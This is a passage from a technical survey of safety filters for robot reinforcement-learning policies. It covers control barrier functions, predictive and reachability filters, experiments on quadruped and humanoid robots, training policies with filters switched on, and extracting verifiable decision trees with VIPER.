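| 1.0 m | 0.8 | 0.8 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.3 | 0.3 m/s |
| 0.2 m | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 m | −0.1 | −0.1 m/s (backing away) |

A robot that starts 1.0 metre away and always drives at the highest permitted speed is still 0.24 metres from the wall after three seconds, and in theory never reaches the limit. As the last row shows, if noise or a modelling error carries the robot past the limit, the same condition makes it back away.

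The gain sets how early the filter intervenes. With a gain of 2, a robot 1.0 metre from the wall could approach at up to 1.6 metres per second, so the requested 1.5 would pass unchanged. Some earlier methods did not let $h$ fall at all, which would stop the robot from approaching the wall. Ames and colleagues call such conditions stronger than necessary.

When a robot can move in several directions, the filter solves a small optimisation problem in every cycle:

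$$\min_u\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert u - u_{\text{policy}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

The filter finds the permitted command $u$ closest to the one the policy proposed. For example, if a robot is 1.0 metre from a wall and the policy proposes moving at 1.5 metres per second towards the wall and 0.5 metres per second along it, the filter reduces the speed towards the wall to 0.8 metres per second and leaves the speed along it unchanged.

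Ames and colleagues prove that the robot stays in the safe set if the model of its motion is accurate, $h$ is smooth enough, and some available command always satisfies the condition. The proof also assumes that commands are updated continuously, but a computer sends them at intervals. A robot 1.0 metre from the wall and moving towards it at 0.8 metres per second would crash before its next command if the interval were 1.5 seconds. Real intervals are far shorter, so the error is usually small. AIhub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021) describes a related method that steers a robot arm along the edge of its constraints. Its developers could make the violations arbitrarily small by updating the commands more often, but could not eliminate them.

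### Looking ahead when the robot has momentum

The wall example assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. A robot moving at 2 metres per second that can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs this much room to stop:

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{2^2}{2 \times 2} = 1 \text{ metre}$$

If the robot is 1.0 metre from the wall, the filter commands it to slow to 0.8 metres per second. Even at full braking, that takes 0.6 seconds and 0.84 metres. The robot is then 0.16 metres from the wall, past its limit and still moving, and it comes to rest touching the wall. The filter's command would be correct for a robot that could change speed instantly, but this robot's momentum prevents that.

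One solution is to subtract the braking distance, as in the earlier limit on distance to a person:

$$h = \text{distance} - 0.2 - \frac{v^2}{4}$$

At 1.0 metre and 2 metres per second, $h$ is now −0.2, which means that the robot should already have started braking, at 1.2 metres. Under full braking, this $h$ stays constant because the braking distance shrinks as fast as the robot approaches the wall. A robot that starts with $h$ at or above zero therefore always has a command that keeps $h$ at or above zero.

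A formula like this is easy to find for one robot and one wall. With many obstacles and more complicated motion, it can be easier to search for a safe plan in each cycle. A *predictive safety filter* passes an action only if it can find a plan that begins with that action, respects every limit and ends in a safe state, such as a standstill. If the proposed action has no such plan, the filter uses the closest action that does. The filter in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) also stores its latest plan, and the robot carries out the rest of that plan if the filter cannot find a new one.

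For example, suppose the robot is moving at 2 metres per second, 1.5 metres from the wall, and the filter checks its action every 0.1 seconds. If the robot drives on for one cycle and then brakes, it will stop 0.3 metres from the wall, so the filter lets it continue. In the next cycle, it is 1.3 metres away. If it drove on for another cycle before braking, it would stop only 0.1 metres from the wall, so the filter blocks this action. The robot instead follows its existing plan, braking now and stopping 0.3 metres from the wall.

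*Model predictive shielding* is a simpler version. As *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) explains, it simulates one fixed backup policy and checks whether that would keep the robot safe, instead of searching for the best plan. This saves computing time but can make the robot too cautious. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) calls this issue "safety evaluation on backup", meaning that the filter assesses the policy's safety by simulating the backup manoeuvre. If the only backup is braking, the filter slows the delivery robot whenever it could not stop before reaching a trolley, even if the policy was about to steer safely around the trolley.

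*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* calculates in advance which states are safe. It works backwards from the forbidden states to find every state from which no action can prevent the robot from reaching one. The remaining states form the safe set. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) describes how engineers turn this result into a filter for learned controllers. The method's main weakness is the amount of computation it needs. If each quantity can take 100 values, a robot described by two coordinates, a heading and a speed has 100 million states, and one described by 12 quantities has $10^{24}$. Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues (2026) note in *Shield-Loco* that this rules out whole-body models of legged robots, and that engineers must repeat the calculation when the scenario changes.

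All four kinds of filter need an accurate estimate of where the robot and the obstacles are. Their other requirements differ:

| Filter | Work before the run | Work in each cycle | What the guarantee assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | Compute the risk of every action in every state | Look up the allowed actions | Correct probabilities, or a complete list of what other agents can do |
| Control barrier function | Find a suitable $h$ | Solve a small optimisation problem | An accurate motion model, frequent updates, and a command that satisfies the condition |
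| Predictive filter | Define a safe place to end | Search for a backup plan | Accurate predictions for the whole plan, and a valid plan at the start |
| Reachability | Compute the safe set | Look up how close the robot is to its edge | An accurate motion model and correct limits on disturbances |

### A four-legged robot among obstacles

*Shield-Loco*, from June 2026, shows how much of this survives on a complicated machine. Shirwatkar and colleagues used a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot whose learned policy turns target footsteps into joint movements. Their predictive filter changes the targets rather than the joint movements:

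1. Simulate the next five footsteps with a full physics model of the robot.
2. If no part of the robot would touch an obstacle, leave the footsteps alone.
3. Otherwise, try hundreds of variations and combine the ones that stay clear of obstacles, make good progress and keep close to the original plan.
4. Send the next footstep to the policy and repeat.

The filter replans about three times a second, while the policy controls the joints 50 times a second. The robot therefore keeps its balance even when the filter is slow.

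In simulated clutter, the filter substantially reduced contact with obstacles, but the robot still touched something in about 30 time steps per run. Most of these contacts happened while a leg was swinging or when the policy took an extra step that wasn't in the plan, and a filter that corrects footsteps has little control over either. Filters based on control barrier functions and reachability did worse, but Shirwatkar and colleagues gave them a much simpler model that treated the robot roughly as a unicycle. The difference in performance may therefore be due more to the models than to the types of filter.

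More computation did not always help. With one version of the search, raising the number of rounds from three to six cut the planning steps with a predicted violation from 9.1 to 6.5 per run, but the time steps with actual contact rose from 28.6 to 45.8. Planning took 0.64 seconds instead of 0.26, so the robot had already moved by the time the better plan was ready.

The real robot completed all its runs through clutter and around larger obstacles, with an external computer doing the planning. Shirwatkar and colleagues do not give a collision rate for them. The filter needs the shape and position of every obstacle in advance. Its search penalizes collisions heavily but does not strictly forbid them, and Shirwatkar and colleagues state that the filter has no theoretical safety guarantee.

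### A humanoid at electrical switches

A November 2026 experiment used a control barrier function to filter commands in a narrower task. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a Unitree G1 humanoid operate one of two neighbouring wall switches with a tool on its wrist. A person controlled the arms through a virtual-reality headset, so the experiment did not test a learned arm policy. The filter's guarantee does not depend on where commands come from, but a learned policy might move the arm into positions that a person would not.

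Before each session, the researchers marked the switches and walls in the robot's camera image, and software represented them as boxes. The filter had to keep the tool at least 5 centimetres from every box except the one around the chosen switch. In each cycle of about 20 milliseconds, the tool could cover at most 35% of the remaining distance to this limit. At 1 centimetre from the limit, it could still approach at 17.5 centimetres per second, so this filter intervened much later than the one in the wall example. If the operator kept pushing at the limit, the arm returned to its starting position and waited for permission to resume.

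In each of 12 rounds, the operator tried to use the chosen switch and then deliberately moved the tool towards the other one. The robot completed 10 of the 12 tasks, and in the other two the chosen switch was out of reach. It never operated the wrong switch. Moving the tool towards the wrong switch triggered an automatic return in 11 rounds.

The mathematical limit applied to the commanded position, which never came closer than 50.00 millimetres to a forbidden box. The arm lagged slightly behind its commands, and its measured distance fell to 49.04 millimetres. The 5-centimetre margin easily covers this error of about 1 millimetre, but safety depends on the arm's actual position.

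In the round without an automatic return, the tool moved past the edge of the forbidden box, where the software could no longer calculate a valid direction away from it, so the filter froze the arm. Because the arm did not move, the calculation kept failing, and the robot stayed frozen for 61 seconds until the operator ordered it back. Freezing did no harm here, but the filter had no time limit on a freeze and no way to recover by itself.

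Twelve rounds with deliberate attempts to reach the wrong switch are good evidence that the filter worked in this set-up, but they are too few to rule out rare failures. The switches also carried no current, and Liu and colleagues did not repeat the real trials without the filter.

Their separate simulation did make that comparison, using a robot finger and a push button. All nine runs finished safely with the complete filter, compared with five of nine without it. A version with a broader permission, which let any part of the hand touch the chosen button's assembly, did little better than no filter, with six safe runs. In all three runs designed to test this permission, the middle finger pressed on the button's guard. The real robot's filter used the same broad permission, although its rigid tool had no other fingers that could make unwanted contact.

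### Moving obstacles and a VLA model

A filter for a VLA model has to exempt the object the robot is meant to touch. Some earlier filters use a separate vision-language model to sort the objects in the scene, but this is slow, so they do it only once, at the start.

Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, found a faster signal inside the VLA model. Such models contain *attention heads*, components that weight different parts of the input. In $\pi_{0.5}$, the model they used, one head consistently put most weight on the object the robot was approaching. Their filter, KNOWS, tracks every movable object and adds up the attention this head gives each one over recent frames. It then treats every object as an obstacle except the one that received the most attention for its size. If no object clearly stands out, it treats them all as obstacles. A control barrier function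 keeps the gripper away from the obstacles, and the robot makes an emergency stop if no safe action exists.

The June 2026 tests used a simulated robot arm. As in SafeDojo's tests, the obstacle stood near the target in Level I and in the arm's path in Level II. In a new Level III, it moved during the task. The comparison filter, modelled on VLSA, received the obstacle's exact position at the start but never updated it. The table averages the results over four groups of tasks. "Safe success" again means finishing the task without a collision.

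| Level | No filter: collisions | Safe success | Position fixed at start: collisions | Safe success | KNOWS: collisions | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 88% | 12% | 18% | 63% | 24% | 60% |
| II | 77% | 20% | 24% | 56% | 31% | 54% |
| III | 76% | 21% | 71% | 26% | 27% | 56% |

With stationary obstacles, KNOWS did slightly worse than the filter that relied on their exact starting positions. When an obstacle moved, that filter was almost useless, while KNOWS kept its collision rate roughly constant.

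The whole check took 49 milliseconds, just within the 50 available in each cycle. Reading the attention took less than 1 millisecond, and finding and tracking objects took most of the rest.

Collisions in about one run in four are still far too many for a robot near people. KNOWS protects only the gripper, so the elbow or upper arm can hit things. Errors in the estimated shapes and positions also cause collisions. Park and colleagues simplified the mathematics for speed, and describe the result as a practical safety margin rather than a formal certificate. They also chose the attention head from only four runs of one group of tasks. The same head worked on the other groups, but a different model would need a new search for a suitable head.

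### When the model is wrong

In the wall example, the robot starts braking at 1.2 metres because the filter's calculations use a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared. If a wet floor halves the actual deceleration, the robot needs 2 metres to stop and hits the wall at about 1.3 metres per second, even though the filter's calculations are correct for the deceleration it was given.

Borquez and Fisac measured this effect with a simulated race car on tracks harder than those it was trained on. Without a filter, the car crashed in 45 of 60 laps. With filters set for the correct tyre grip, it never crashed. They then lowered the grip without adjusting the filter. With a permissive filter, which let the car come close to the track's edge before intervening, there were now 10 crashes in 60 laps. With a cautious version there were none, but the car was about a second slower per lap on the normal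 track.

They also tried adjusting the level of caution to the policy's confidence, measured by how closely the current sensor readings resembled its training data. This version had no crashes at either grip level and was as fast as the permissive one on the normal track. But the confidence score could not detect the loss of grip. It fell at sharp corners because their shape was unfamiliar, and those happened to be where low grip was dangerous. It would not have detected a slippery patch on a familiar corner.

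A predictive filter can fail after a small error, because its search has no solution if the robot ends up even slightly outside the region where a valid plan exists. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, add a second search that can break the limits, with a penalty, and always has a solution. It steers the robot back to where the normal filter works, though the robot may still break the limits on the way.

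### When the filter does not see the danger

The CORE trials suggested that a filter can enforce its limits correctly and still fail because its model of the scene is wrong. Its guarantee does not cover obstacles the sensors miss or hazards nobody has listed.

Late information causes a milder version of this problem. If the robot's data about the corridor is 0.1 seconds old, a robot driving at 2 metres per second and a person walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second are 35 centimetres closer together than the filter calculates. Gao and colleagues therefore require fresh estimates and a justified limit on their error, which the filter can add to its margin.

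Many filters use a backup that needs no learned component. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) considers this much too conservative for robots that cannot do their task without learned perception. Its method instead restricts normal operation so that a safe fallback remains available if perception fails, and designs the fallback together with the monitor that detects the failure. The design also has to allow for mistakes by the monitor.

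### When no safe action is left

Sometimes the limits conflict. If people approach the delivery robot from both ends of a narrow corridor, it may have no movement that keeps half a metre from all of them. A filter that checks only the next step may not detect this until no safe movement is left. In AIhub's example of a group of predators and their prey, the prey can avoid each predator at every step and still end up trapped. Preventing this requires checking further ahead and making assumptions about how the others will move.

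The filters above must still send a command when their calculation has no answer. In that case, a shield picks the least risky action, the 2018 predictive filter follows its last plan, Liu and colleagues' filter freezes the arm, and KNOWS makes an emergency stop. Of these fallbacks, only the predictive filter's stored plan is guaranteed to be safe, and only while the model that produced it remains correct.

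Stopping is not always safe either. A delivery robot might block a fire exit, and a four-legged robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall. A robot arm carrying water can spill it by stopping too abruptly, as in the test that Tsai and colleagues cited. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a stricter goal than stopping, which is to reach a *minimal-risk condition* where the vehicle can safely remain. The fallback must get there in a finite time and respect the safety limits throughout. For a car, that could mean driving to the hard shoulder rather than stopping in its lane, so the steering and sensors must still work.

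Even a simple fallback needs checking. When Liu and colleagues tried a new standing position for the humanoid, the arm's return position was 4.92 centimetres from the forbidden box, just under the 5-centimetre minimum. Moving the robot back about 19 centimetres fixed this but put one of the switches out of reach. They added a check that blocks startup unless the return position is at least 10 centimetres from the neighbouring switch's box.

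## Training with the safety filter switched on

A safety filter works with any policy, so engineers can train a policy without one and add it before deployment. They can also leave the filter on during training, which protects the robot while it explores but changes the experience the policy learns from. In the earlier doorway example, the delivery robot's policy proposes 1.2 metres per second and the filter sends 0.4 to the wheels. The resulting reward is for driving at 0.4. If the training data doesn't include the correction, the learning algorithm credits that reward to the proposed 1.2.

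### The filtered decision process

Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the action that the filter sends to the motors when the policy proposes action $a$ in state $s$. The learning algorithm then faces a Markov decision process with different next-state probabilities and rewards:

$$P_\phi(s' \mid s,a) = P(s' \mid s, \phi(s,a)), \qquad r_\phi(s,a) = r(s, \phi(s,a))$$

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) treats the filter as part of the environment and calls the result the *filtered MDP*. In the delivery robot's filtered MDP, proposing a speed above 0.4 metres per second at a doorway makes no difference.

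Many researchers had assumed that a filter must cost some performance. Oh and colleagues prove that it need not, under four main assumptions. Every training run starts in the safe set, rewards are bounded, neither the environment nor the filter changes over time, and the filter is perfect. A perfect filter always keeps the robot in the largest possible safe set, and it never changes an action that would have done so anyway. The argument runs as follows:

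1. The filter sends out only safe actions, and every safe action passes unchanged. From any state, the robot can therefore do exactly what a robot restricted to safe actions could do.
2. The best achievable value of a state is the highest total of immediate reward and discounted future value over the available actions. Since the available actions are the same, so is the equation for this value:

$$\max_{a}\left[r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')\right] = \max_{a \text{ safe}}\left[r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')\right]$$

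3. With bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1, this equation has only one solution. The best value in the filtered MDP therefore equals the best value of any policy that is always safe.
4. With the same filter after training, the policy earns what it earned in the filtered MDP. If it is within some small amount of the best there, it is within that amount of the best safe policy.

The robot also stays safe throughout training. Because the filtered MDP is an ordinary MDP, an algorithm that provably converges on ordinary MDPs converges here too, if its usual conditions still hold. The theorem covers the end result of training and does not guarantee that training will be fast.

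Real filters are rarely perfect. Suppose the delivery robot's fastest safe route goes through a narrow gap and gives a reward of 10, while a detour gives 8. If an overcautious filter blocks the gap, no amount of training will get the robot more than 8. If a learned filter wrongly allows an unsafe shortcut with a reward of 12, training will push the policy towards that shortcut unless the reward also penalises crashes. The second error seems worse because optimisation tends to find it.

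A filter that keeps learning breaks another assumption, that the policy's environment stays fixed during training. *FAITH* (2026) trains its filter alongside the policy and keeps old records of unsafe situations so that the filter doesn't forget them. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, use data to estimate a set of states within which a robot can probably stay safe for a given number of steps. Their guarantee covers the calculation for one fixed set. They describe the version that keeps updating the set from the same data as a practical template that would need a further argument to certify.

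### Zero violations in simulation

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem with a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In one task the car drove to a goal among pillars, and in the other it followed a circle inside a square wall. They trained a fallback policy and a network that estimates safety, then built two filters from them. The value filter relies on the network's estimate. The rollout filter, like model predictive shielding, allows an action only if the fallback policy could then bring the car safely to a stop.

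With the rollout filter, the car had no violations in either task across five training runs. With the value filter, it had some because the filter's network made errors, but fewer than with CPO or with ordinary training that ended an attempt at the first violation. The filtered policies earned at least as much reward as the policies from those two methods. On the circle task, the car also learned faster and earned a higher final reward with the rollout filter, probably because it spent less time on attempts that ended at the wall.

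These results support the theorem, but the violation counts cover only task-policy training. Training the safety networks took another 2 million simulated steps, compared with budgets of 100,000 and 150,000 steps for the two tasks. The rollout filter's look-ahead also has to match the environment, which is much easier to achieve in simulation.

### Which action gets the credit?

The theorem compares the best possible policies, but an algorithm still has to find one. The robot in the earlier example is 1.0 metre from a wall and may approach it at no more than 0.8 metres per second. The filter reduces proposals of 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5 to 0.8, so they all earn the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this *action aliasing*. If the best speed is 0.6 and the policy proposes 1.5, training with an accurate critic does not lower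 the proposal towards 0.6, because the critic's estimate is the same for every proposal above 0.8.

Another approach treats the filter as the last layer of the policy and calculates how the executed action changes with the proposed one. This is possible when the filter is *differentiable*, meaning that the slope of its output with respect to its input can be calculated. It doesn't help in the wall example, because changing the proposal from 1.5 to 1.4 leaves the executed speed at 0.8, so the slope is exactly zero. With a critic, errors in its estimates can move the policy off this flat region by chance.

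Markgraf and colleagues compared the two approaches on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and an energy-management task. They proved that both approaches produce identical updates for algorithms that sample actions at random and whose critics value only states. With TD3, whose policy is deterministic, the differentiable version did clearly worse on three of the four tasks, and several of its runs never converged.

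The usual remedy is to penalise each intervention in proportion to the square of the correction. With weight $w$, the penalty is $0.49w$ for proposing 1.5 and $0.01w$ for proposing 0.9, so lower proposals score better again. With remedies of this kind, the best differentiable version matched or beat the ordinary version with a penalty, but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute.

The penalty need not affect the best safe policy, which can propose safe actions directly and never incur it. But a policy that explores with random noise will keep triggering the filter if its best route runs along the edge of the safe set. This may be why penalties slightly reduced the reward of one algorithm, A2C, on the navigation task, where the shortest path passes close to obstacles. They helped A2C considerably on the pendulum and the quadrotor.

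Designers must also decide whether to store the proposed action or the filtered one in the training data. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) bases this choice on the type of algorithm. On-policy algorithms such as PPO learn by making their own recent actions more or less likely, so they need the proposed action. Off-policy algorithms can also learn from actions they did not choose, so they can store either one and treat the filter as an expert.

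In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) compared storing the proposed action with storing the executed one. "Run time assurance" is an aerospace term for a safety filter. On a pendulum task with a maximum score of 1,000, PPO averaged 988 with proposed actions and 851 with executed ones, even with the filter on. The off-policy algorithm SAC scored about 984 either way. Hamilton and colleagues attribute PPO's lower score with executed actions to too little exploration, but the mismatch between stored and chosen actions seems at least as likely a cause.

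### A differentiable filter for a walking robot

In October 2026, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, presented a filter that avoids most of the extra computing time. Five networks estimate the probability that a four-legged robot will stay up for a set number of steps. The filter approximates the effect of a small change in the action by a straight line, so one formula gives the correction:

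$$u^{*} = u_0 + \frac{\max(0,\; c - a^{\top}u_0)}{\lVert a \rVert^2 + \sigma^2/\lambda}\; a$$

Here $u_0$ is the proposed action, $a$ is the direction that raises predicted safety fastest, and $c$ is the level that $a^{\top}u$ must reach. The filter leaves $u_0$ unchanged if $a^{\top}u_0$ already reaches $c$. $\sigma$ measures how much the five networks disagree, and $\lambda$ is a constant. The filter makes a smaller correction when the networks disagree more, which is questionable for a safety device. However, the large value of $\lambda$ limits this effect, and the filter also gives more weight to the pessimistic networks.

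Training adds an *anticipation loss*, which pulls the policy's proposals towards the corrected actions. It works much like an intervention penalty, but acts on the policy directly rather than through the reward.

Ju and colleagues tested a simulated Unitree Go2 on flat and uneven ground, adding noise to its actions and giving it sudden pushes. Ordinary PPO failed quickly under action noise. Their method had the highest success rates overall, ahead of PPO with a learned control barrier function. A lookahead of 25 steps (half a second) worked best. At 50 steps, the filter became too restrictive, which lowered the reward and sometimes the success rate.

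In tests with pushes, the learned safety predictor also classed 8% of unsafe episodes as safe on flat ground and 18% on uneven ground. The reported comparisons vary the safety predictor and its horizon but not the anticipation loss, so they don't show how much the differentiable part contributed.

### Learning to compete behind a filter

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) introduces S2C, which first trains a filter against a simulated opponent that tries to make the robot fail. It then takes the simpler approach of training the task policy with that filter in place, without an intervention penalty or any gradient through the filter, and keeps the filter at deployment.

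The test was a game in which two Go2 robots try to reach each other's end of a small field. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Wu and colleagues extend the 2025 theorem to such games. With perfect filters, the equilibrium policies are *non-exploitable*, meaning no opponent who also plays safely can gain by targeting their weaknesses.

S2C was compared with policies trained without a filter, which were then given the same filter at deployment. The second game has one attacker and one defender. "Safe" is the share of games in which a given robot committed no violation.

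| Training method | Equal game: wins | Safe | Attack and defence: wins | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| End the run at a violation | 56.0% | 84.2% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| Same, filter added later | 51.3% | 87.6% | 46.0% | 69.1% |
| Lagrangian | 37.2% | 69.1% | 63.0% | 67.6% |
| Same, filter added later | 44.6% | 91.5% | 49.5% | 75.7% |

In the equal game, adding the filter after training made all four comparison methods safer and changed their win rates by at most 7.4 points. In the attack-and-defence game, the win rates of three of the four fell by between 10 and 22 points. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies keep proposing unsafe actions, so the filter keeps interrupting them. This is good evidence for training with the filter the robot will later use.

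Training with the filter on also complicates the case for readable limits. An engineer can easily widen a margin from 0.5 to 0.8 metres, but the policy then has to work behind a filter it did not train with, and may need retraining.

On the real robot, S2C reached the line in 7 of 10 attacks against a human opponent and stayed safe in 8. The next-best method reached the line in 5 and stayed safe in 6, but with so few trials the difference could easily be chance. S2C also fell far short of the theorem's perfect safety, with violations in about one in ten simulated games and in 3 of 20 hardware trials across both roles. Wu and colleagues leave guarantees for imperfect filters to future work.

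### Can the policy manage without its filter?

A policy that has always been trained with a filter may never learn to avoid danger itself. Under the theorem, proposing an unsafe action that the filter corrects to the best safe action is as good as proposing that safe action directly, so the policy gains nothing by avoiding unsafe proposals.

Hamilton and colleagues tested this worry most directly. They trained 880 policies on a pendulum and two simulated spacecraft-docking tasks, with ten random seeds per setting, and tested each policy with the filter on and off. The table shows docking results for PPO with two filters, both of which switch to a backup controller at the last moment. One decides when to switch by simulating the backup controller, and the other uses a safe set defined in advance.

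| Task and filter | Intervention penalty | Success, filter on | Success, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, simulated backup | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D, simulated backup | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D, simulated backup | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D, simulated backup | Yes | 89% | 92% |
| 2D, predefined safe set | No | 85% | 83% |
| 2D, predefined safe set | Yes | 88% | 89% |

They conclude that policies sometimes come to depend on the filter, that chance in training plays a large part in whether this happens, and that penalties make it less likely. On the pendulum, PPO policies trained on their own proposed actions did as well without the filter as with it.

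The success rates understate how much the policies rely on the filter. In the fifth row, removing the filter barely affected docking, but the policies then broke a speed limit in an average of 155 out of 230 steps. With the penalty, they broke one in about 1 in 700 steps. A test for reliance therefore has to count violations as well as completed tasks.

Later work has mostly not addressed this question. *Safety Filtering While Training* repeats the warning about dependence but considers it harmless if the filter stays on. *Learning When to Act* (2026) removed both the filter and its penalty from a system that chooses how long to wait between commands. Performance fell on a pendulum, a cart-pole and a quadrotor, and the quadrotor strayed about three times as far from its target. This shows that the filter and penalty together helped, but not whether a policy trained with the filter could work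 without it. Oh and colleagues and Wu and colleagues always deploy the filter, and do not report testing their filter-trained policies without it.

Keeping the filter on is reasonable as long as it works. But a blocked sensor or a wet floor can make it fail, and a policy that relies on it then provides no backup protection. The evidence on how often policies rely on the filter comes mainly from small simulated tasks in 2022, so anyone deploying such a robot should repeat the test in simulation with the filter on and off.

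### Explaining the policy and filter together

Most explanation methods describe only the network, but the robot's behaviour comes from the network and the filter together. In the docking runs without a penalty, the predefined-set filter overrode the policy in about 69% of steps, so a decision tree that matched the network perfectly would describe what the spacecraft did in less than a third of steps. For the delivery robot, such a tree could give the explanation "the corridor is clear, so drive at 1.2 metres per second" while the filter slows the robot to 0.4 metres per second.

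Proposals that the filter always corrects can also be arbitrary. Without a penalty, training treats proposals of 0.9 and 1.5 near the wall the same, so an operator should not read the higher number as a sign of recklessness. An intervention penalty probably makes proposals more informative, because their distance from the limit then affects training.

An accurate account of one decision therefore needs at least the proposed action, the executed action and the limit that caused any difference. That record still leaves out the filter's influence on what the robot learns. Wu and colleagues noticed that feints and abrupt stops appeared earlier in training with S2C, and attribute this to the filter braking or steadying the robot near danger. A delivery robot trained the same way might slow down before a doorway because approaching faster had brought no benefit during training. The log would then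 show no intervention, even though the robot learned to slow down because of the filter.

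## Policies that people can read and verify

An engineer who cannot explain a neural policy can replace it with a readable one. For robots this is usually a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the robot's measurements that ends in an action. Researchers claim that a person can read such policies, that a solver (a program that searches for proofs and counterexamples) can verify them, and that an engineer can repair them without retraining. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a tree with thousands of tests is too long to read, but a solver may still be able to verify it and a program can find and edit its faulty parts.

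### Turning a network into a tree

Trees are hard to train by trial and error. A small change to a threshold can switch the action abruptly, so ordinary training methods have no smooth slope to follow. The usual solution is to train a network first and then fit a tree that imitates it. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), does this in rounds, with the network as the expert:

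1. Let the current tree control the robot for several runs and record the states it reaches. In the first round there is no tree yet, so the expert is in control.
2. Ask the expert which action it would take in each recorded state, and add the answers to those from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training set from all the records, picking a state more often if a mistake there would be costly.
4. Fit a new tree to this set with a standard method that repeatedly chooses the measurement and threshold that best separate the actions.
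5. After the last round, test all the trees and keep the best one.

The tree has to be in control because its small errors lead to situations the expert would never get into. A tree trained only on the expert's runs would have few examples of how to recover from them.

The weight in the third step is the reward at stake in a state:

$$w(s) = V^{*}(s) - \min_a Q^{*}(s,a)$$

Here $V^{*}$ and $Q^{*}$ are the expert's value function and Q function. Suppose the delivery robot can expect a return of 70 in an open corridor, or 65 after the worst possible action. When a person steps out of a doorway, it can expect 60, or −10 after the worst action, so the weights are 5 and 70. Even if only 2 records in 100 show a person stepping out, they make up about 22% of the new training set. This reduces the risk that the tree agrees with the network 98% of the time but fails when a person steps out.

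The weight depends only on reward, so it does not emphasise a hazard that the reward leaves out. Some training methods produce no Q function, so VIPER instead uses the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to each action. The weight then reflects how much those probabilities differ, which may not match how serious a mistake would be.

On the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes, each either a test or a final action, to match the network's perfect score. An older imitation method without VIPER's weighting needed 7,967 nodes. Bastani and colleagues also proved a limit on how much reward an idealised version of VIPER can lose, but the proof does not cover decision trees.

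### What a solver can prove

The most complete proof by Bastani and colleagues concerns a simplified Pong with a single paddle at the bottom and walls on the other sides. The decision tree had 31 nodes and played 50 test games perfectly. They used the Z3 solver to check whether a ball starting in the upper half of the field always returns there within 40 steps. If it does, the same argument applies after each return, so the paddle never misses, however long the game lasts. Because the tree and the ball's motion are both piecewise linear, the question can be written as linear inequalities, which Z3 uses to search for a starting position from which the paddle misses. It found one near the edge of the field, where the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball.

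Their other checks were narrower. For cart-pole, a task in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright, the proof covered only the first 10 steps of a 200-step run and used a simplified model of the motion. For the original Pong, they had no model of how the game moves, so they could not prove anything about winning. They measured only how far the inputs could shift before the tree changed its action. This took less than 3 seconds per state, whereas a specialised tool for networks took between 12 seconds and over an hour. The measurement does not show whether an action is right, because the tree can keep choosing a wrong action when the inputs shift slightly.

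*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, November 2026) showed how much a 10-step proof can miss. It uses *reachability analysis*, which follows whole sets of states at once. Suppose the delivery robot starts 1.9 to 2.1 metres from a wall, moving towards it at 0.8 to 1.0 metres per second, and its tree makes it brake below 2.0 metres. The threshold splits this set into two boxes, one where the robot brakes and one where it drives on. After 0.1 seconds, the second box covers distances from 1.90 to 2.02 metres. This range straddles the threshold, so the next step splits the box again. The software repeats this and checks whether any box touches a forbidden state.

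The new box also contains combinations that cannot occur, such as 2.02 metres at 1.0 metre per second, so the method can raise a false alarm. It never misses a real danger in the model, so a verdict of "safe" proves that the model is safe.

König and colleagues used VIPER to extract 21 trees for cart-pole, with limits of 2 to 128 leaves (nodes that give an action). They could not prove any of the trees safe for 200 steps, and for 20 of them they found actual starting positions that led to failure. The three best trees averaged at least 490 points out of 500 and passed the 10-step check. One of these three failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting positions, so a thousand test runs would have about one chance in 8,000 of revealing the fault. The robot earns a point for every step until it fails, so the score already measures safety, which makes these results strong evidence for verifying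 policies as well as testing them.

The proofs need an exact model of the motion and cover a fixed number of steps. Even for cart-pole, which has four measurements, the analysis often ran out of memory before step 200. The delivery robot has many more measurements, and nobody has an exact model of the people around it. A solver could at best prove that the robot avoids them as long as they don't exceed an assumed speed.

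### Repairing a tree

A counterexample gives an engineer something specific to fix. Bastani and colleagues examined their counterexample by hand and found a group of states where the Pong tree chose a clearly poor action. They added one test at the top of the tree that picks a safer action in those states, and Z3 then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Making the paddle slightly longer also worked.

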